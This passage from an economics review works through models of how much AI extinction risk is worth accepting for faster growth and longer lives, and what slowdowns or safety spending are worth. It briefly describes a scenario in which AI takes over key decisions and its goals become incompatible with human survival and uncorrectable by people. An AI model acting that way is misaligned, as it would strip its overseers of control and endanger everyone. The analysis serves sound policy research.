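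The median estimate among AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey was a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. If the whole 10% were extinction, it would be about twice the risk that growth alone can justify at γ = 2, but only about a third of the risk that growth and longer lives can justify together. Whether AI would greatly extend life therefore matters more to this comparison than how fast it would make people richer.

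### Why longer lives count for so much

Halving mortality in the model doubles life expectancy to 200 years and lowers the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the value of using the AI rises to

7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) ≈ 458

and δ* rises to 1 − 325/458, or 29%. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, δ* would still be 26%. Almost all of the increase comes from the extra years. Extra consumption can add at most one unit of utility to a year, but each extra year of life adds between 6 and 7. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units", since one adds years of life and the other removes them.

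*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises the paper as showing that explosive growth outweighs existential risk only if utility is nearly logarithmic or people expect to live much longer. That is right for large risks, but growth alone justifies a risk below 4.9% even at γ = 2.

The model overstates how much life people would gain from lower mortality. It assumes that the chance of dying is the same at every age, so halving it doubles everyone's remaining years. In reality, an adult's chance of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Halving it at every age would give a 40-year-old the death rates of a 32-year-old, which would add about eight years of life, compared with 100 in the model.

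For a 40-year-old with exactly 40 years left, a discount rate of 1% a year and γ = 2, growth of 10% justifies a risk of 6.5%. Adding eight years of life raises this to about 20%, and doubling the remaining years to 80 raises it to 45%. Eight more years is a big improvement by historical standards, and the risk it could justify is far above most estimates for the next decade.

But these figures compare AI with no AI. If a safer, narrower system used only for medical research could provide the same eight years, the riskier system would add only faster growth, and the acceptable risk would fall back to about 6%.

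### Giving more weight to the future

A lower discount rate reduces δ* if AI doesn't extend life, but raises it if AI does. Jones tests this by lowering the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%, so births add to the weight of the future faster than discounting reduces it. He assumes AI makes consumption unlimited. With γ = 2, δ* falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality doesn't change, and rises from 30% to 91% if AI also halves mortality.

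A society that cares more about the distant future would accept less risk for faster growth. It has more to lose from extinction, and it gains less from AI because ordinary growth would make people in the distant future rich anyway. If the total discount rate fell to zero, no risk would be worth taking just to get rich sooner.

The rise to 91% depends on population growth. The birth rate is constant in the model, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. The total discount rate is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, which makes the future with AI worth about eleven times as much. Jones's second example removes this effect by assuming that the same number of people are born every year, and that nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans then doubles total welfare, so δ* is 50%.

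Other threats to humanity also lower δ*. Growiec and Prettner show in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that extinction risk adds to a society's discount rate just as individual deaths do, while births reduce it. If these other threats carried an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, with or without AI, δ* in this case would fall from 91% to 78%.

### Why poorer people may accept more risk

When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life rises steeply with consumption, even when expressed as a multiple of consumption. At γ = 2, that multiple is 6 for an American with average consumption, 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much and 13 for someone who consumes twice as much. Jones concludes that people in poor countries, and poorer people in the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. The table applies his second model to these three people, with γ =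 2.

| Consumption | Acceptable risk for 10% growth | Acceptable risk if mortality also halves |
|---|---|---|
| Half the US average | 10% | 33% |
| US average | 4.9% | 29% |
| Twice the US average | 2.4% | 27% |

The risk that growth alone can justify varies fourfold with income, but income makes little difference once AI also extends life, because extra years are valuable to rich and poor alike. With γ = 1, income hardly matters in either case. The acceptable risk for growth alone ranges only from 39% for the poorest of the three to 34% for the richest.

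The table fits Chevalier's worry that poorer countries will take more risk with AI. It also implies that a society should become more cautious as it gets richer. A country that has used one risky technology to double its consumption should accept only about half as much risk from the next.

All of this assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household that can't buy the assets that would gain most from AI, such as founders' stakes and shares in unlisted companies. AI may raise or lower this household's consumption. The household can veto AI by permanently giving up a fixed share of its consumption, which represents the cost of the heavy government intervention needed to halt progress. It may veto AI even if the winners would gain enough to compensate the losers. If it could buy the restricted assets, its consumption would grow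 along with everyone else's, and it would benefit from AI as long as people survived.

For example, suppose AI is equally likely to double a household's consumption or to halve it. Consumption rises by 25% on average, but with γ = 2, the household's utility goes from 6 to either 6.5 or 5, an average of 5.75. The household would therefore refuse the gamble even with no extinction risk. Poorer people own few shares and may depend more on wages that AI could reduce, so they could reasonably want less AI than the table suggests.

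The people who decide may also be unlike any of the three in the table. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide for everyone. They think these people have shown unusually little aversion to existential risk, and that competition may push them to take the gamble anyway. If γ is 2, the richest people should be the most cautious about AI, so the heads of AI companies must have a much lower γ, expect a much lower risk, or have other reasons for going ahead.

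### Growiec and Prettner's lower limits

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner ask the same question and reach far more cautious answers. They start with four probabilities: that AI able to do all human work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), that its goals are then incompatible with human survival (p₃), and, if they are compatible at first, that they later become incompatible and people can't correct them (p₄). The probability of disaster is

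p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four are 50%, this comes to 19%. Unlike Jones's one-time risk, the last term allows for a disaster long after the AI takes over.

They assume that consumption grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover and at 5% to 40% with one. Utility is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log C when γ = 1

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. A person at that minimum has a utility of zero, the same as death.

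Their preferred case has γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% after a takeover. In that case, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28%. The limit is about 0.001% with γ = 2 and 45% with γ = 1. They first write the 0.28% result as 0.0028%, but their table lists it as a probability of 0.0028, and they use the correct percentage later in the paper.

They also consider a delayed disaster. If extinction were certain but came later, using the AI would be worthwhile in their preferred case only if people had at least 196 years first. Accepting certain extinction can be worthwhile in this calculation because, at a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens after 196 years counts for only about 0.3% of the future's total weight. If the risk instead grew steadily with consumption, they find that AI would never be worth using in this case.

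Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their table supports this only when γ is 1 or less. With 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 34% to 88% if γ = 1, but lowers it from 0.0013% to 0.0002% if γ = 2. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so the gap in utility between people with AI and people without it keeps growing, and more patient people care more about those later gains. When γ is above 1, both groups eventually get close to a limit, so more patient people give more weight to years in which AI makes little difference.

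### The value of life behind those limits

Growiec and Prettner say that C starts at today's level of consumption, without giving a number, but their results imply one. With γ = 2, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the acceptable risk is approximately

0.03 × (1/0.0475 − 1/0.33)/C ≈ 0.54/C

where 0.0475 and 0.33 are the discount rate plus each growth rate. Their table gives 0.0000115 for this case, so C is about 47,000. The results for γ = 1 and γ = 1.5 imply the same number.

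In Growiec and Prettner's calculation, today's consumption is therefore 47,000 times the subsistence minimum. The average American consumes about $47,000 a year, which suggests that they entered consumption in dollars and in effect set subsistence at $1 a year. The replication files they published in May 2026 should show whether they did.

The starting level, C, matters because it determines the value of a year of life, v(C). When γ = 1, the formula gives v(C) = log C, so at a C of 47,000 a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption. It is worth about 430 years when γ = 1.5, where v(C) = 2(√C − 1), and about 47,000 years when γ = 2, where v(C) = C − 1. For someone who consumes $56,000 a year and has 40 years left, the value of a statistical life would be $24 million, nearly $1 billion and $105 billion, respectively. The US agencies use $10 million to $14 million.

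Jones avoids this problem by adjusting the constant ū for each γ so that a year of life is always worth 6 years of consumption. The last column of the table shows Growiec and Prettner's model with the same adjustment and everything else as in their preferred case, including 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

| γ | Years of consumption that a year of life is worth | Their acceptable risk | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
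|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

The adjusted results are close to Jones's, and the remaining differences come from faster growth and heavier discounting. At γ = 2, the value of life accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two papers. In the preferred case, the same adjustment shortens the time people would need before certain extinction from 196 years to 63.

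Raising the subsistence level from $1 a year to a more realistic $1,000 would have much the same effect. The acceptable risk would be about 9% at γ = 1.5 and 1.2% at γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner conclude that with realistic risk aversion, society should avoid this kind of AI unless it is almost completely safe. That conclusion depends on valuing life about 70 times as highly as people's own choices about small risks suggest if γ is 1.5, and nearly 8,000 times as highly if γ is 2.

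### What people would pay to make a rich future safe

Growiec and Prettner also calculate WTP, assuming this time that nobody can stop AI. They ask what share of consumption people would give up every year, for ever, to be certain of a safe and fast-growing future. They report results only for γ = 1, because with higher values people would pay almost everything or prefer not to build the AI. For a one-time risk p, their formula reduces to

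w = 1 − exp(−p × (log C + g/r))

where g is the growth rate with AI and r is the discount rate. With C at 47,000, growth of 30% and discounting of 3%, the bracket is 10.8 + 10, or 20.8. Removing a 10% risk is then worth 87.5% of consumption.

| Danger removed | WTP, as a share of consumption each year |
|---|---|
| 1% risk of immediate extinction, then 1% risk of extinction after 50 years | 25% |
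| 10% risk of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| 10% risk of immediate extinction, then 10% risk of extinction after 50 years | 94% |
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |

The high value of life matters less here. Valuing a year of life at Jones's 6 years of consumption instead of 10.8 lowers WTP for removing a 10% risk from 87.5% to 80%. The growth term, g/r, accounts for most of the increase over the 45% that people would pay if consumption stayed constant. People who expect to become very rich have more to lose, and they can later give up most of their consumption without suffering much. Even with γ = 2 and a year of life worth 6 years of consumption, they would pay 88%.

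For the same reason, these percentages can't be used as a budget for today. If consumption grows at 30% a year, people who give up 87.5% of it will consume as much as they do now after about seven years, and far more later. Growiec and Prettner still apply the 92% in the last row to American consumption in 2023, which gives $17.3 trillion a year, or 64% of GDP. To pay that before AI had made them any richer, Americans would have to live on about $4,500 a year each.

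Growiec and Prettner also claim that society should pay at least 10% of consumption a year even if Yann LeCun is right about the risk. This claim rests on the case in the first row of the table, where the total risk is about 2%. LeCun's estimate is below 0.01%, at most a two-hundredth of that. They get from 0.01% to 2% by assuming that the AI has already taken over, which has only a 0.5% chance of happening in their own illustration of LeCun's view. For a risk of 0.01%, their formula gives a WTP of 0.2% of consumption.

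For the 0.1-point cut in the running example, the formula gives about 2% of consumption a year. Multiplying by the value of a statistical life gives a similar figure, 1.8%, but people would pay that for only ten years and out of today's consumption. The 2% would continue for ever and grow with the economy, so nearly all of the money would come from people much richer than people are today.

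## Pricing a slowdown of automation

A government could limit how fast companies automate work with AI, so that regulators, researchers and workers can keep up. Such a rule lowers output while it lasts, and it may delay medical advances. The risk reduction needed to break even depends heavily on whether the economy later makes up the lost growth.

### Growth lost or only postponed

Suppose a rule leaves consumption 3% lower than it would otherwise have been. At today's consumption, that is $1,680 a person each year, or about 2% of output. If the gap lasts 40 years, roughly the time an average American has left, the total loss is 1.2 years of consumption. A VSL of $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption, so the break-even risk reduction is

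1.2 ÷ 180 ≈ 0.67 percentage points

If output catches up after ten years, the loss is only 0.3 of a year's consumption, and a fall of 0.17 points is enough.

The loss from a one-year delay depends on whether AI would raise consumption once or keep raising its growth rate. If AI would raise consumption by 10% once and then add nothing more, a country that starts a year late reaches the same level a year later. It loses a tenth of one year's consumption, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points. If AI would instead add one percentage point to growth every year, the country stays 1% behind. Over 40 years it loses 0.4 of a year's consumption, and the break-even risk reduction rises to 0.22 points.

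Output might also catch up because chips and algorithms keep improving during the slowdown, so AI leaps ahead when the rule ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that such a sudden leap could be riskier than steady progress. The slowdowns that reduce output least may therefore also do less for safety.

Discounting reduces the cost of a lasting loss, because much of that loss lies decades away. It also reduces the value of preventing a later extinction. The table gives the break-even reduction in risk, in percentage points. These figures are new calculations, not published estimates. The last row values a life at 122 years of consumption, as in Jones's baseline.

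| Assumptions | Loss lasts 40 years | Output catches up after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Discounting at 1% a year | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Discounting at 1% a year, extinction ten years away | 0.81 | 0.23 |

The 0.1-point cut in the running example would not justify a 3% loss in any of these cases. Without discounting, it would justify giving up 1.8% of consumption for ten years, or 0.45% for 40 years.

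### How much growth is at stake

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary too much to settle the cost of a slowdown. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use a 2023 forecast by Chui and colleagues that AI and other automation would add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year to US growth between 2023 and 2040. At the low end of that range, a five-year delay would permanently lower consumption by 3%, while at the high end a ten-month delay would have the same effect. To break even, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.13 percentage points at the low end and 0.8 at the high end.

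Jones's 10% growth would add 8 percentage points to annual growth. The same multiplication as before gives a break-even reduction in catastrophe risk of 1.8 percentage points for a one-year delay. That is too high because it ignores how much growth raises the value of life and lowers the value of extra consumption. With Jones's utility formula, 40 years of life left and no discounting, the delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 1 point when γ = 1 and 0.3 points when γ = 2.

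Some people object to a slowdown because so much of the American economy now depends on AI investment. The economist Justin Wolfers, who writes Platypus Economics, answered in September 2026 that Americans should "get a little more comfortable with losing that bet". He estimates that the investment equals only a year or two of GDP growth. For a $29 trillion economy growing at 2% a year, that is about $0.6 trillion to $1.2 trillion, or $1,700 to $3,400 per person. Losing all of it would be worthwhile if the slowdown cut extinction risk by 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points.

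Wolfers thinks the real stakes, good and bad, run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. At $10 million each, the lives of Americans now alive are worth $3.4 quadrillion, which supports the lower figure. Reaching quintillions would require counting many future generations or valuing life much more highly. But a slowdown could also cost far more than investors would lose. Losing 3% of consumption for 40 years would cost about $23 trillion, roughly 20 times the larger estimate of the investment.

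Data-centre construction is an even poorer guide to the cost of a slowdown. Yglesias (2026) argues in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that subtracting it from recent GDP growth doesn't show how the economy would have grown without AI, because the workers and materials would have been used elsewhere. They can't all move to other uses overnight, so an abrupt halt could still cause a recession, but that loss would be temporary.

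### Deaths from delayed medicine

Suppose 1% of people die each year and AI would halve that rate. Each year of delay would then result in the deaths of 0.5% of people, or about 1.7 million Americans. A 0.5% risk of extinction would cause the same number of expected deaths.

The loss is smaller when measured in years of life, because most people who die are old. If each of those 1.7 million people would have gained ten years, each loses a quarter of the 40 years that extinction would take from the average person, and the delay is equivalent to an extinction risk of about 0.13 percentage points. If every death counts equally, as in EPA's method, the delay is equivalent to the full 0.5 points.

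This is one of the main arguments for moving quickly. The next table adds the medical loss, at ten years per death, to the loss of growth from a one-year delay.

| What a one-year delay postpones | Break-even risk reduction | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points of growth | 0.13 points | 13% | 1.3% |
| 0.6 points of growth, and halved mortality | 0.26 points | 26% | 2.6% |
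| 3.6 points of growth | 0.80 points | 80% | 8% |
| 3.6 points of growth, and halved mortality | 0.93 points | 93% | 9.3% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 10% can justify a year's delay if safety work removes a few percent of that risk during the year. If they think the risk is 1%, the work has to remove a much larger share, and in the last row it has to remove nearly all of the risk.

Starting work on a treatment a year late means an extra year of the deaths it would prevent, even if the treatment takes 15 years to reach patients. New treatments take years to pass clinical trials, and Bostrom doubts that AI slightly short of human level would reduce deaths quickly, but these lags only postpone the extra deaths. A slowdown causes fewer extra deaths if the rule leaves medical AI alone, or if the AI it slows would have done little for medicine.

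A delay would also harm some people more than others. Bostrom puts the yearly chance of death for a healthy person in their early twenties at about 0.05% to 0.08%. Halving it would lower that person's risk by about 0.03 percentage points a year. For a person with a 5% chance of dying this year, halving the risk would lower it by 2.5 points. Old and sick people therefore have the most to lose from a delay, while making AI safer first would benefit young people most.

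### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

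(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, since 170,000 people already die every day.

A high limit doesn't mean that people should launch immediately, because waiting may make the launch safer. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, and safety work reduces the launch risk from p₀ at a steady rate r. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

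t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

People should therefore launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). At that point, another year of safety work would save no more expected years of life than people would lose through ordinary deaths during that year. The table uses his formula with m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400.

| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
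|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety work is very slow, and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. If the risk starts at 1%, as in the running example, launching immediately is best under the model in all four rows.

The results depend partly on an assumption that overstates the harm of delay. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the next few years. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the world's population a year. With that rate, and safety work that lowers the risk by 10% a year, the launch threshold falls from 19% to about 6%. If the risk started at 20%, people would wait roughly a decade rather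 than eight months.

The threshold also depends on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only eight years, the threshold at the same rate of safety progress would be about 3%, even with Bostrom's death rate. A society facing a 10% risk would then wait about 11 years instead of launching at once. Discounting at 3% a year has a smaller effect, lowering the original threshold from 19% to 15%.

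Bostrom also thinks a pause would do the most good once a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest then, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years, depending on what tests show. If he is right, a rule that slows automation evenly over ten years incurs much of its cost at times when delay adds little safety.

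Bostrom doesn't present any of this as a policy recommendation. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The paper counts only people now alive, and he notes that his 2003 work found very long delays could be worthwhile if all future people count.

### Pauses in Jones's growth model

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, allows pauses in the Jones model in which each year of using AI adds to the risk. He first assumes that the economy grows at 2% a year without AI, whereas Jones assumed no growth, so giving up AI sacrifices less growth. With 10% growth with AI, a 1% yearly risk and γ just above 1, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15.

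He then considers a six-month pause before using AI that would bring 30% growth. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. He reports a gain only when γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses are around 0.4%.

Finally, he lets society choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. His published results include pauses of 5 years, which lower the yearly risk to 0.6%, and 13 years, which lower it to 0.27%. In most other cases, society does not pause. In August 2025 he announced an error in the code. The program sometimes settled on a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. He left the original table unchanged and published new code, under which pausing is worthwhile in more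 cases.

The correction matters when γ = 2, a common assumption. Recalculating from his stated assumptions, with a 2% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, gives a best pause of about 14 years, which nearly doubles the benefit of having AI compared with using it at once. Even the six-month pause that lowers the risk to 0.95% is better than no pause, though by less than 0.1% of the value of the future, so his reported losses at higher γ also need checking.

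Pausing is worthwhile in this case because, with γ = 2, extra consumption is worth little compared with survival. The model leaves out medical gains, and including them would shorten the pause. It also assumes that waiting by itself makes AI safer, but Houlden stresses that a pause would need to come with investment in safety research.

### Gradual adoption when harm is irreversible

Delay can also give people time to find out whether a technology is dangerous. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a new technology raises growth in every sector that adopts it but may turn out to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so they should adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and in others later.

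The numerical example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the harm takes an average of 20 years to appear. After 20 years without trouble, the probability that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The damage to a sector is between one and five times what it produces with the technology, and half of the sectors using it can't go back to the old technology. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

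A more productive technology should spread more slowly because the damage from a mistake grows with the technology's power. With a discount rate of 4%, lasting damage that grows at 2.6% a year has a total present cost of 71 times the first year's damage. If it grows at 3.8%, the total is 500 times. A sector in which harm would cost three times output should wait about 35 years before adopting the technology at the lower growth rate, and about 48 years at the higher one.

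If damages are small compared with output, the result reverses and faster growth favours faster adoption. The result also depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn more from early use, which would justify trying the technology in a few sectors. The lack of bad news is a weaker guide to the risk of extinction, because people can learn little from a decade without disaster about the danger from systems that nobody has built yet.

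Their analysis still suggests a cheaper rule than slowing all automation. Firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the harm they cause. A regulator could make the most dangerous sectors wait until a set date and let safer ones adopt freely. If the sectors that had to wait accounted for a third of AI's contribution to consumption, the loss would shrink from 3% to 1%, and the break-even reduction in risk over ten years would fall from 0.17 to 0.06 percentage points.

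### When faster growth lowers total risk

Slowing down could also increase the total risk over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with dangers that come from being at a certain level of technology, such as being able to engineer pathogens before anyone can reliably stop them. If this stage lasts 20 years at a risk of 0.5% a year, the total risk is about 9.5%. Getting through it in 10 years lowers the total to about 4.9%, while halting progress partway through leaves people exposed to the danger indefinitely.

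Wealth can also make people safer, because richer people give up more of their output for safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same mechanism in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, where faster growth raises the yearly risk but can mean fewer dangerous years. Growiec and Prettner point out that this could fail with AI, because if the AI's values are fixed before anyone realises that growth is increasing the danger, nobody may act to reduce it.

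Other dangers come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new experiment carries the same risk whenever it is done, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But suppose one experiment in a year carries a 1% risk, and two in the same year together carry 4% because researchers have less time to check each one. Spreading them over two years then halves the total. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the December 2025 version of the paper that states this exception: faster growth increases the risk of developing technologies if that risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments.

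Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Slowing growth below that rate would reduce output and increase that risk. Their result does not show whether AI development is now faster or slower than that rate.

The general argument for growth also concerns growth in all technologies together. In an example from the 2024 version, safety improves at a fixed pace while dangerous technology speeds up, and the acceleration makes eventual catastrophe certain. A rule that slows risky AI while safety research continues does the reverse, so the general argument doesn't count against it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* similarly suggests that several years in which safety technology advances ahead of dangerous technology could be quite valuable if transformative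 AI is close.

### What can shrink the risk reduction

A slowdown is worth its cost only if the risk falls while it lasts or people use the time to reduce the risk. If researchers make no progress and nobody learns anything, the country faces the same danger a few years later, having lost output and perhaps lives. Postponing a danger has some value because people live through the extra years first, but Δ should count only the fall in risk that remains after the delay.

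Developers may also move abroad or continue in secret. Bostrom warns that a pause could shift work to less cooperative countries, or to military programmes if the rule exempts national security. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead for extra testing, since this needs no new regulator and is less likely to drive work elsewhere. But he thinks current leads are only a few months.

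An agreement with rivals would preserve more of the risk reduction. Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed that the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances but keeping current, safe uses of AI. Keeping those uses would also reduce the output lost.

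A slowdown can also delay AI that protects people, for example by detecting new pathogens or defending against cyberattacks. Suppose a rule costs 3% of consumption for ten years and must lower extinction risk by at least 0.17 percentage points to be worth that cost. Safety research during the slowdown would lower a 1% risk by 0.3 points if everyone took part, but half of that reduction is lost because rivals don't slow down. Delaying protective uses adds 0.05 points of risk. The net reduction is therefore 0.1 points, which is too small to justify the rule. If the rivals joined, the net reduction would be 0.25 points, which is large enough.

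## Testing how far the answer depends on the inputs

Nobody has measured the risk of extinction from AI, the share of that risk that money could remove, or how much each dollar spent would reduce it. An analyst has to guess these values, but can change each guess in turn and see how much the recommended budget changes.

### How spending changes with the risk estimate

In Jones's 2025 baseline, spending can remove at most half of the extinction risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. The table keeps these assumptions and changes only the risk over ten years. In the middle column, the figures for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2% are the ones Jones published, and the others are new solutions of his equation. The last column covers the cost in all ten years.

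| Extinction risk over ten years | Optimal spending in Jones's units, share of GDP a year | Optimal spending with all ten years of cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 46.2% | 23.2% |

Counting ten years of cost makes the same protection ten times as expensive, so the entry for 5% in the last column is the same as the entry for 0.5% in the middle column.

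Optimal spending is zero until the risk reaches about 0.24% in Jones's units, or 2.4% with the full cost. Below that threshold, even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Above it, spending rises steeply and then more slowly. In the baseline, doubling the risk raises optimal spending by about 7 percentage points of GDP a year for ten years. If further cuts in consumption were no harder to bear than earlier ones, the increase would be roughly 10 points a year, or one year's GDP in total, which is enough to halve the removable risk again.

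Raising the risk estimate from 1% to 10% multiplies the published budget by only 2.5, while lowering the estimate from 0.5% to 0.2% reduces the budget to zero.

Willingness to pay for a small cut in risk has no threshold, because it is proportional to Δ. The answers from acceptable-risk models change most abruptly. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% cuts the best length of AI use from 40 years to zero if γ = 1. But a wrong choice near the point where the answer switches loses little expected utility. At a yearly risk of 1.6%, the best plan is to use the AI for 2.5 years, which gives an expected utility per year of life of 6.005, compared with 6 for refusing the AI.

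### Changing the other inputs

The next table shows the results of changing one baseline input at a time. The middle column gives Jones's published results. The last column gives a new calculation of the dollar value of the safety that the first dollar buys, counting the cost in every year. Spending is worthwhile only if that value is above $1.

| Change from the baseline | Jones's optimum, share of GDP a year | Safety bought by the first dollar |
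|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| Removable share φ of 0.2 | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| Removable share φ of 0.8 | 20.8% | $0.68 |
| Effectiveness ξ of 0.2 | 7.2% | $0.14 |
| Effectiveness ξ of 0.8 | 12.5% | $0.98 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | $0.52 |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | $0.26 |
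| One future generation counted | 29.5% | $1.27 |

The last column is based on Jones's simplification that GDP equals consumption. If measured against actual output of $86,000 a person, every figure in the column would be about a third lower, and the figure in the last row would also fall below $1.

Halving the risk has the same effect on spending as halving the VSL, because only their product enters the equation. A disagreement over whether a life is worth $5 million or $10 million therefore matters as much as one over whether the risk is 0.5% or 1%. Experts disagree about the risk by far more than a factor of two, so a better estimate of the VSL would do little to narrow the range of budgets.

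Optimal spending peaks at about 16% of GDP when the effectiveness of safety measures (ξ, in Jones's units) is a little below 0.5. It is lower if the measures work either worse or better than that.

The time until the danger arrives changes both the yearly budget and the total. Spending 16.9% of GDP for five years comes to 0.8 of a year's GDP, while 10.2% for 20 years comes to two years' GDP. The lives saved also count for less when the danger is later, since a 40-year-old would lose 35 years of life if extinction came in five years, but only 20 if it came in 20 years.

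### When the best budget is zero

The condition for spending nothing follows from the effect of the first dollar. Suppose a country spends a small fraction h of one year's GDP on safety. This removes a fraction of about −ln(1 − ξ) × h of the removable risk, φδ. If V is the value of the life people would have left, in years of consumption, the gain is −ln(1 − ξ) × h × φδV. The cost is h. Dividing the gain by the cost gives what each of the first dollars buys:

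R = −ln(1 − ξ) × φ × δ × V

Optimal spending is zero when R is 1 or less. With the baseline values, R is 0.693 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122, or 0.42.

Jones's version multiplies R by the length of the period, T, which raises the baseline figure to 4.2. His paper uses the approximation ξT × WTP, which gives 3. The approximation gives a threshold risk of about 0.33% instead of 0.24%, because it understates how much the first dollars reduce the risk.

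With a figure of 4.2, no single pessimistic value in the table brings Jones's budget to zero, but most pairs do. A risk of 0.5%, a VSL of $5 million, a φ of 0.2 and a ξ of 0.2 can be combined into six pairs, and five of them give zero. The sixth, the low risk with the low VSL, gives 0.6% of GDP. The budget can be zero even without a low risk, since a φ of 0.2 and a ξ of 0.2 are enough at Jones's baseline risk of 1%. Jones, however, describes the cases with little or no spending as essentially a low risk combined with ineffective safety measures.

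With the full cost counted, spending is worthwhile only if some inputs take optimistic values. A risk above 2.4%, a ξ above 0.81 or a VSL above about $24 million is enough on its own. Raising φ alone isn't enough, because the first dollar would buy only 85 cents' worth of safety even if money could remove the whole risk. But a φ of 0.8 is enough when combined with a second optimistic value. The optimum is then 3.4% of GDP a year with a risk of 2%, or 2.5% with a ξ of 0.8.

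### Ten million simulations

Jones also varied several inputs at once. He solved the model 10 million times, drawing each input at random from a range in which every value was equally likely:

- an extinction risk of 0% to 2%
- a removable share of 0 to 1
- an effectiveness of 0 to 0.99
- a VSL of $5 million to $15 million
- a danger 5 to 20 years away

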